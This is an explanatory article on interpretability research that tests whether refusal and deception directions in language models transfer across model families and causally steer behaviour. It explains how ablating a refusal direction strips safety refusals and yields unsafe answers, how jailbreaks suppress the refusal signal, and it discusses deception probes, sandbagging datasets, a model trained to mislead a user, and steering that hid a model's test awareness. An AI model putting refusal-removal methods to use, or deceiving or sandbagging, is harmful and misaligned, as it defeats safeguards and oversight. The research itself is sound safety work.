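# Testing whether interpretability findings hold across language model families and causally steer behaviour

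## Directions, probes, steering and the meanings of transfer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such networks. It often links a concept, such as refusing a harmful request, to a recognisable pattern in the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Researchers use these patterns to detect or change a behaviour, and some hope to build safety monitors on them.

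Most of the early findings came from a narrow set of models. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed work published up to August 2024. Of the ten most used models, nine had 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and eight were Meta's Llama models or derivatives. It is unclear how well results from these models apply to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that every experiment studies a "model instance" with one architecture, one set of starting parameters and one training dataset, and that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of instances would be.

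### Activations and the residual stream

The usual design for a language model is the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. The list has a fixed length, the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, so what travels upward is a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

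x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the stream for token i as it enters the layer. The attention step (Attn) adds information from token i and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 3,200 activations, so a researcher has to choose which ones to use. Arditi and colleagues used those at the formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead averaged the activations from a single layer over the whole reply.

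### Reading a concept and changing it

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the point lies further along that direction when more of the concept is present. This assumption is convenient and often works, but it is still disputed. Wehner and colleagues describe rival proposals in which concepts form clusters, circles or curved surfaces.

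The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of prompts that involve the concept and on a contrasting set, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), and v = r / ‖r‖

Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives a vector v of length 1 in the same direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate r at every layer and every formatting token, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. r picks up everything that differs between the two sets, so if the harmful prompts are also longer, v will partly represent length. Wehner and colleagues therefore prefer matched pairs of prompts, which differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.

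A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The weights w also define a direction, which may differ from the difference-in-means direction v because v runs between the centres of the two sets, while probe training favours any weights that separate the sets.

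Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, but the dictionary may not contain a feature for the concept a researcher wants.

Reading an activation leaves the model's behaviour as it was. Steering changes the activation while the model runs, by adding a scaled copy of the direction:

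h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If α is too large the text falls apart, so Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tuned it to stay below that point. Ablation removes whatever the activation already has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Arditi and colleagues steered only at the layer that had supplied the direction, but ablated the direction at every layer so that no later layer could write it back into the residual stream. Using refusal as their example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that whether a concept is readable and whether changing it changes behaviour are separate questions.

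### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had a width of only 2, and that four prompts gave these made-up activations:

| Prompt | Activation h | Score h·v |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (7, 1) | 5 |
| Harmful B | (3, 9) | 9 |
| Harmless C | (3, −1) | 1 |
| Harmless D | (1, 3) | 3 |

The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Using v as the weights of a probe produces the scores in the last column. Prompt A, for example, scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. A cut-off at 4.5, halfway between the average harmful score of 7 and the average harmless score of 2, sorts all four prompts correctly.

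Steering prompt D with α = 5 gives (1, 3) + (3, 4) = (4, 7), which raises its score from 3 to 8, well into the harmful range. If v controls refusal, the model should now refuse this harmless request. Ablating v from prompt A gives (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which has a score of 0, below the scores of both harmless prompts. Ablation removes the coordinate along v, so it does not turn a harmful prompt's activation into a typical harmless one.

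AUROC and the false positive rate both measure how well a detector works. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in all four possible pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.0. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and it depends on the cut-off. At 4.5 the rate is zero, but at 2 the detector also flags harmless prompt D, so the rate is 50%.

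AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, but a working monitor has to use one. A false positive rate of 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. To compare two detectors fairly, researchers therefore often fix this rate, as Bosco and Srinivasan did at 5%, and measure which detector catches more of the harmful prompts.

### Why a direction cannot simply be copied

A model family is a group of models from one developer with a common design and training lineage, such as Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Usage varies a little. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) defines a family as models from one provider that typically share features such as pre-training method (pre-training is the long first stage of training on text) but differ in size or later tuning. Arditi and colleagues count Llama-2 and Llama-3 as separate families.

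Architecture, the type of network, is a broader category than family. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are different families, but all are transformers, which move information between tokens by attention. A state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba has no attention and instead carries a compact memory forward from token to token. RWKV-6, a recurrent model, works similarly but uses a different update rule, and Zamba2 combines attention and state-space layers. Bosco and Srinivasan tested all of these types because most earlier work on refusal directions had used only transformers.

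The most obvious obstacle to copying a direction from one model to another is that their widths may differ, and vectors of different lengths can't be added. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) lists widths of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5,120 for Microsoft's Phi-4. But Mistral-7B has the same width as Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-9B the same as Qwen2.5-7B, so within each pair it is at least possible to add one model's direction to the other's activations.

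It still goes wrong because the coordinates are largely arbitrary. Every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through learned weight matrices. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that you can therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function from entirely different numbers. They did this to a small trained transformer, after slightly changing its normalisation step, and its performance barely changed.

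In the two-dimensional example, a second model could store every activation rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and still behave identically to the first. But if a researcher copies v = (0.6, 0.8) from the first model to the second, the harmful prompts score 5 and −3 and the harmless ones score 3 and −1. Both pairs average 1, and the AUROC drops from 1.0 to 0.5.

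In practice, training makes some coordinates differ from the rest. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values in a few coordinates of the stream, which should not happen if all coordinates were equivalent. They suspect the cause is the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes a stream with no preferred axes before training and some afterwards. These differences do not seem to be enough to make coordinates correspond across models.

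McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, all with the same architecture and a width of 512. The best-fitting rotation between two copies looked like one drawn at random. A sparse autoencoder from one copy reconstructed another's later-layer activations less accurately than a constant guess would have, and a single rotation recovered most of the lost accuracy. McCann also copied three steering vectors across unchanged. They disturbed the receiving models' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they had disturbed the original's, so a vector in the wrong coordinates can still disrupt a model. These models are tiny, and McCann leaves the test on models above 10 billion parameters open. Still, it seems safe to conclude that models of the same width need not share coordinates. If copies of one model don't, there is little reason to expect Llama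 and Mistral to.

### Meanings of transfer

The word "transfer" covers several different results in this literature, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Method transfer means that the same procedure, run afresh on another model, gives the same kind of result. Arditi and colleagues ran theirs on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, computing a refusal direction from each model's own activations and never copying a vector between models. In the rotated example, recomputing the difference in means in the second model gives (−0.8, 0.6), which works as well there as (0.6, 0.8) did in the first. Method transfer can therefore fully succeed even when copying a vector fails completely. It shows that the procedure is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the directions found in different models correspond to each other.

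Direction transfer is the more demanding result. A researcher finds a direction in one model, carries it into another with a learned map, and checks that it still works there. In *PRISM* (2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues need such a map even between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a mapped steering vector made the receiving model answer in a chosen language, but this worked well only for some languages. Bosco and Srinivasan report direction transfer between architectures, from a transformer to a state-space model.

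A probe can also transfer, or fail to transfer, to new prompts within one model, where a change of coordinates can't explain a failure. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Probes trained on examples from those datasets scored 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe relied on features specific to role-play. A direction that fails in a second model may fail for the same reason. If an experiment changes the model and the prompts together, its results can't show whether the failure comes from the new coordinates or the new prompts.

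Trott adds that two models can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another. Trott proposes comparing mechanisms by their function, their position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and their geometry. Trott tested some of these on attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, that attend to the preceding token. Across Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs each, such heads tended to appear after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position was much less consistent. In these terms, method transfer is mainly a claim about function, while direction transfer is closer to a claim about geometry.

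### Why refusal and deception

Refusal became a standard test case largely because it is easy to detect. Chat models tend to decline requests with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and Arditi and colleagues counted any reply containing one as a refusal. This crude check doesn't show whether a reply without those phrases is harmful, or even coherent, so they also used a second model to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Still, a researcher who steers or ablates a refusal direction can find out within minutes whether the behaviour changed.

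Deception, by contrast, matters because a successful lie looks like an honest answer from the outside, which is why many researchers name deception detection as a key use for interpretability. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. An honest mistake does not qualify, and it is unclear whether playing a deceitful character on request does.

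The same property makes a detector hard to test. Testing requires reliably labelled examples, and labelling an example "deceptive" makes a claim about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues mention a model that developers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but they are probably a trained reflex rather than an attempt to make her believe anything. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the situation, for instance by changing what the prompt implies about the listener's beliefs, and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Refusal experiments seldom need that step, so refusal is an easier test of a method than deception.

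## What observation and intervention can each prove

A researcher studying refusal can record a model's activations, change them, or ask what would have happened in one conversation if they had been different. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, arranged these types of question as rungs on a "causal ladder": association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, with refusal as their running example.

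### The causal ladder applied to refusal

On the lowest rung, association, the researcher only observes. Given prompts labelled by whether the model refused, the question is whether the activation h helps to predict the label:

P(refusal | h) ≠ P(refusal)

If a probe predicts refusal well, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or that any later layer uses the information. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, which triggers the refusal by one route and leaves a trace in the probed layer by another. The probe would score just as well even though the trace plays no part in the refusal.

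Intervention means changing h and observing the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write this as do(x), which means replacing the rule that normally sets a variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the system alone. In medicine this usually takes a randomised trial, but in a language model a researcher can do it almost literally, by overwriting an activation with a chosen value h′ and letting the later layers run. The researcher then compares P(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. Steering, ablation and activation patching (copying in an activation from a different prompt) are all interventions. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. That doesn't make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a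 model's refusals).

A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt where a jailbreak worked. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions behind the observed run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed, so the answer applies only to that run.

It is less clear how the counterfactual rung applies to language models. Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed may not give a true counterfactual, even when random sampling is switched off and the transformer is deterministic. The edit can also alter how the rest of the network processes the activation, in which case the result partly reflects the editing procedure. Joshi and colleagues think most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really interventional, and leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual.

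A pilot study checked how often papers claim too much. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 186 claims from 50 papers, and several other language models graded them again. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording implied a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided, typically because a paper described a patching result with a word like "encodes". The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The graders agreed only moderately, and many researchers probably use "encodes" to mean "can be decoded from". The study therefore measures how easily readers could read too much into a claim, and it isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

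### Estimands and identifiability

Even an experiment on the right rung of the causal ladder may not have a unique answer. In causal inference, the estimand is the exact quantity researchers want to learn, such as the change in refusal rate when they add αv at layer 15. An equivalence class is a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. An estimand is identifiable if every explanation that fits the assumptions and the evidence gives it the same value, so researchers can learn that value even if they can't tell which explanation is true.

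New kinds of experiment can split an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

### Why steering only proves control

In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering prompt D with α = 5 added (3, 4) to its activation and moved it from (1, 3) to (4, 7). Suppose that the second coordinate has no effect on the later layers, and that refusal becomes more likely as the first coordinate grows. Then adding (3, 0) or (3, −4) works as well as adding (3, 4), because each raises the first coordinate to 4. We can therefore identify the effect of steering but not the direction the model uses. It would be wrong to conclude that (0.6, 0.8) is the model's refusal variable, even though steering with it works every time.

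Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

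One experiment used steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector barely changed how strongly a classifier detected the trait. The average standardised difference was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and researchers conventionally treat anything under 0.2 as negligible.

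The proof is sound as an approximation, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. In a second test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, and in Qwen it shifted the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering had. A perpendicular vector of that size therefore changes the output, but Venkatesh and Kurapath did not report trait scores for it. Another comparison is better evidence for the narrower point that a trait score can't single out one direction. They extracted steering vectors by two methods. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, but the standardised difference in trait scores stayed below 0.27 in every case.

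Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a "control handle". Saying that the model has a refusal variable is a stronger claim, because it means that the model's own computation uses that variable. Evidence for this would include the vector working on quite different prompts, affecting little besides refusal, and combining predictably with other interventions. Specificity controls also help by ruling out that any push of the same size would have the same effect. Adding a direction can show that it is sufficient to produce refusal, but not that it is necessary, because other routes through the network may produce refusal without it. Researchers can partly address this by testing whether they can restore the behaviour where it is absent and disrupt it where it is present.

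This matters less if the goal is only to increase refusals, because any vector in the class will do that, at least on prompts like those tested.

### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability as a "license to transfer causal effects" from a population where researchers ran an experiment to one where they can only observe. They draw a causal diagram and mark every variable that may behave differently in the two populations. If the marked differences affect only quantities researchers can measure by observation, the effect is transportable.

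The simplest case in Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) is two populations that differ only in age. The effect in the new population is then the effect at each age, weighted by the new age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), age) · P*(age)

where the asterisk marks the new population. The same formula works for prompts. Suppose steering raises refusal by 60 percentage points on English prompts and 20 points on others. A test set with equal numbers of each shows an average rise of 40 points. If 90% of real traffic is not in English, the expected rise is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 points.

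This corrects for a different mix of prompts, but it assumes that the effect on each kind of prompt stays the same. Between two models, that is exactly what is in doubt. For an intervention in one model to predict the result in another, several facts about them have to match:

- **The intervention.** A dose of a drug is the same thing in two cities, but a direction from Llama only makes sense in Qwen after passing through a learned map. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, proved a condition for this: if the activations correspond linearly on the prompts used to fit the map, a carried direction can go wrong only in the part those prompts don't cover.
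- **The later layers.** They have to respond to the change in the same way. A good map doesn't guarantee this, since one model may use information that the other merely stores, or have a backup route that cancels the edit.
- **The starting point.** A push that tips one model into refusing may leave another well short. This is the easiest mismatch to fix, because researchers can measure typical activations in the second model and adjust α.

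*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that findings about how models process input should carry over between architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. It compares models' activations with a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before the model's decision and 0.274 in those after it. Intervening on the single most influential attention head flipped 43% to 63% of outputs in models with standard multi-head attention, but 20% in models where heads share some components. Similar activations are only associational evidence. They make it more plausible that an intervention will carry over, but the intervention still needs testing.

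With open-weight models, researchers can often rerun the experiment instead of relying on transportability theory. The theory matters more for models whose internals outsiders can't access, and for models that don't exist yet.

### What population a claim covers

Transport concerns one pair of models, but papers often make claims about language models in general. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks which population of models such a claim covers. He imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads", attention heads that link adjectives to their nouns, in the small model Pythia-14m and reports them as heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. Read literally, this finding covers only that one trained model. If someone retrained it from a different random start, there would be basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job, because the numbering of heads within a layer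 is arbitrary.

A claim about attention heads can generalise only if it describes them by something like their function and names the population it covers, such as retrained copies of Pythia-14m, all Pythia sizes, or all transformers trained on English. Trott's study of heads that attend to the preceding token shows that the choice of population matters even for a very simple mechanism. The training curves of these heads correlated at 0.99 between retrained copies of one size and at 0.95 between sizes, and larger models systematically developed the heads earlier and more sharply. These results are good evidence about Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the largest Trott tested, but much weaker evidence about a Llama model with 70 billion.

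Testing more models helps less than it would if they were a random sample. Companies release models for commercial and research reasons, so the available ones are not representative of all possible models. Many also share a lineage, and ten derivatives of Llama are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

One objection is that automated tools will eventually search each new model from scratch, so nobody will need to generalise across models. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models differ to make sense of the results. That seems right, but lacking such a theory would matter less if automated searches were easy to run.

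### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much theory. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for judging methods by their success on "proxy tasks". These are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal the team can't test directly, such as detecting deception in future systems.

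The argument comes partly from the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and in the first half of the year it mostly tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda admits to learning little from this about whether the technique was useful. Concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with new kinds of data, and they mostly didn't. The team also notes that partial understanding can be enough. Anthropic researchers used a simple steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, which exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

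Causal evidence still counts under this approach. Google DeepMind counts a successful prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, and gives the ablation of a refusal direction as an example. But researchers do not need to establish what a model's "true" variables are first.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. Several internal explanations may fit the same success, and some will fail under new conditions. They cite the same weakness of sparse autoencoder probes as Google DeepMind does, but interpret it as a failure of identification, meaning that the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. The pragmatists acknowledge this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and so does well on a benchmark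 but misses strategic deception.

The causal camp is right that success on one task doesn't show where a method will stop working. It promises to predict which changes in conditions will break a method, but so far it has mostly explained failures after the fact. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that testing such predictions remains future work. Until someone tests them, the best available check is probably to try a method under many deliberately different conditions, which both camps recommend.

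The table below applies the ladder to the main kinds of study in this field.

| Kind of study | Type of evidence | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new prompts | Association | The concept is decodable from this layer on prompts like these |
| Steering in one model | Intervention | Adding this direction changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Ablation in one model | Intervention | The behaviour on the tested prompts depends on something the ablation removes |
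| Same method on many models | Same as in each single study | The procedure gives this result in models like those sampled |
| Direction carried to another model, with specificity controls | Intervention | This direction, and not just any push of equal size, controls the behaviour in both models |
| Activation monitor in live use | Association | The score predicts the behaviour on this traffic, at a stated false positive rate |
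| Steering in a safety audit | Intervention | The edit changes this model's behaviour in the audited scenarios |

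## Intervention experiments on refusal

Most causal work on refusal builds on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in each of 13 chat models that they describe as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later researchers have asked whether it is the only such direction, what it represents, whether it works in other languages and for other kinds of refusal, and whether a random direction would have had the same effect.

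### The necessity and sufficiency tests

The harmful instructions came from four public safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Chat models refuse most of the harmful instructions and answer most of the harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ both in what the user asks and in how the model responds, and a difference in means cannot separate these two differences.

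A model with 32 layers and five formatting tokens would yield 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 harmless ones. They looked for a direction that stopped refusals when they removed it, caused refusals when they added it, and otherwise changed the output little. The final tests used different prompts, so the results aren't just a product of picking the best of many candidates.

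The first experiment tested whether the refusal direction is necessary for refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and gave many more unsafe answers. The second experiment tested whether the direction is sufficient. With the direction added, the models began to refuse requests from a set of 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

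The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), whose developers had used two types of safety training. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's training method.

Calling the direction "necessary" for refusal is still too strong. Llama-2's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of test requests after the researchers removed the direction, compared with 62.9% without the prompt. The researchers suspect that the model could still follow instructions, including an instruction to avoid harm. If so, the direction is necessary for the refusals that safety training instils, but a model can also refuse because its instructions tell it to.

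There is also some evidence that models use the direction when nobody intervenes. In Qwen 1.8B, a jailbreak text that stopped the model from refusing also reduced its activations along the direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random text of the same length did not. This is one text in one model, but it connects the direction to a refusal failure that happened without steering, which steering experiments alone can't do.

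The main weakness is that the ablation and addition tests compare each edited model with the unedited model, not with one edited along a random direction.

### Side effects on other abilities

An intervention that damaged the whole model might also stop refusals, so the result has to be read alongside any side effects. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on the edited models. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores by at most 1.4 points on MMLU (general knowledge), 0.7 on ARC (school science) and 1.5 on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). These changes are clearly too small for general damage to explain the loss of refusals.

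TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was an exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the same five models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer resembles a refusal, so removing refusal may itself explain part of the drop. But Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found other refusal directions whose removal lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average. At least some of the drop therefore comes from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

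Knowledge and arithmetic benchmarks can also miss changes in judgement. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods on three models, found that weakening refusal often worsened commonsense moral judgement, by up to 26%.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They used an optimiser, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that met two criteria: adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful prompts while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged.

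They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. The search found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as dimensions were added, and it weakened faster in small models. One plausible reason is that larger models have wider residual streams, with more room for separate directions.

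A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. As with prompt D earlier, different directions can work equally well because they share the one component that later layers use. Even perpendicular directions can share that component. For example, if later layers use only the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises that coordinate, and removing either direction from the activation (4, 0) halves it to 2.

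Perpendicular directions can also interact further up the network. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged:

r · (h − (h·v)v) = r·h

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. If a later layer reads v and writes to r, removing v also weakens r. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and observed that ablating either one reduced the other in later layers.

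They therefore set a stricter standard, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones). They still found several directions that met this standard and affected refusal clearly more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not weaken it further, which suggests that those directions were versions of one signal and the independent directions were not.

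This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate controls, but weaker evidence that training built several mechanisms, because an optimiser can find directions that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that some inputs can suppress one of the independent directions, but they found those inputs by searching for them. They also generated their optimiser's target answers by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the new directions could be.

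### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A direction that controls refusal might represent the decision to refuse or the judgement that a request is harmful. Gemma's reply about yoga is consistent with both, since the model may have treated yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal and then filled in the usual reason.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token before the reply. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for harmless requests it had answered at the second. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness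 at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one.

Because this pattern is only a correlation, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* extracted a direction at each position and steered models with each one. Both directions made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them. The paper therefore used a "reply inversion" test, which adds a question after the request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should then answer "Certainly" instead of refusing. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

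The test shows convincingly that the directions have different effects. It is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical start to a refusal. The refusal direction could be producing "No" regardless of that judgement.

Other results also suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction with a training method that links the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

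Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the formatting tokens, where activations mostly reflect how the model will respond. The direction they chose therefore probably represents refusal more than harmfulness, even though they found it using prompts that differed in harmfulness.

### Refusal across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and tested models from four families. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased the share of harmful requests that the models answered (the compliance rate) in every language where they had previously refused reliably. This suggests that the direction does not merely encode English phrases such as "I'm sorry". Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about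 as well, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90%. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

Yoruba was the outlier. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English, so ablation had few refusals to remove.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, corrected for this ceiling in a replication on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The corrected score is the share of the remaining room for change that the ablation uses up:

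Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance with Bashkir prompts from 88% to about 72%. The final rate would look like a success without the baseline, but the corrected score is −1.30. The Tajik direction scored 0 on Tajik prompts. The English direction had a substantial effect in all four languages, as did the Belarusian direction in every language but Bashkir, where its effect was small.

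Adding the English direction avoids the ceiling because it lowers compliance. It cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

The simplest explanation is that the model has a largely shared refusal mechanism which Bashkir and Tajik prompts rarely trigger. Difference in means can't recover a refusal direction from prompts that the model hardly ever refuses, so the failure of those two directions more likely reflects the extraction method than a separate Bashkir mechanism. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmful and harmless prompts in these languages also produced heavily overlapping activations. The universality claim is therefore best supported for languages in which safety training already works.

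### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions they can't answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the user asks how to find a phone number for a fictional character, a private individual in the same building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. The model should refuse the first two for different reasons and answer the others.

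This design removes much of the ambiguity in comparing harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones, because the topic and wording stay nearly the same. For each type of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the matched answerable prompts from the average on the refused prompts. They did this in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in a version of each that they had tuned to make both types of refusal reliable.

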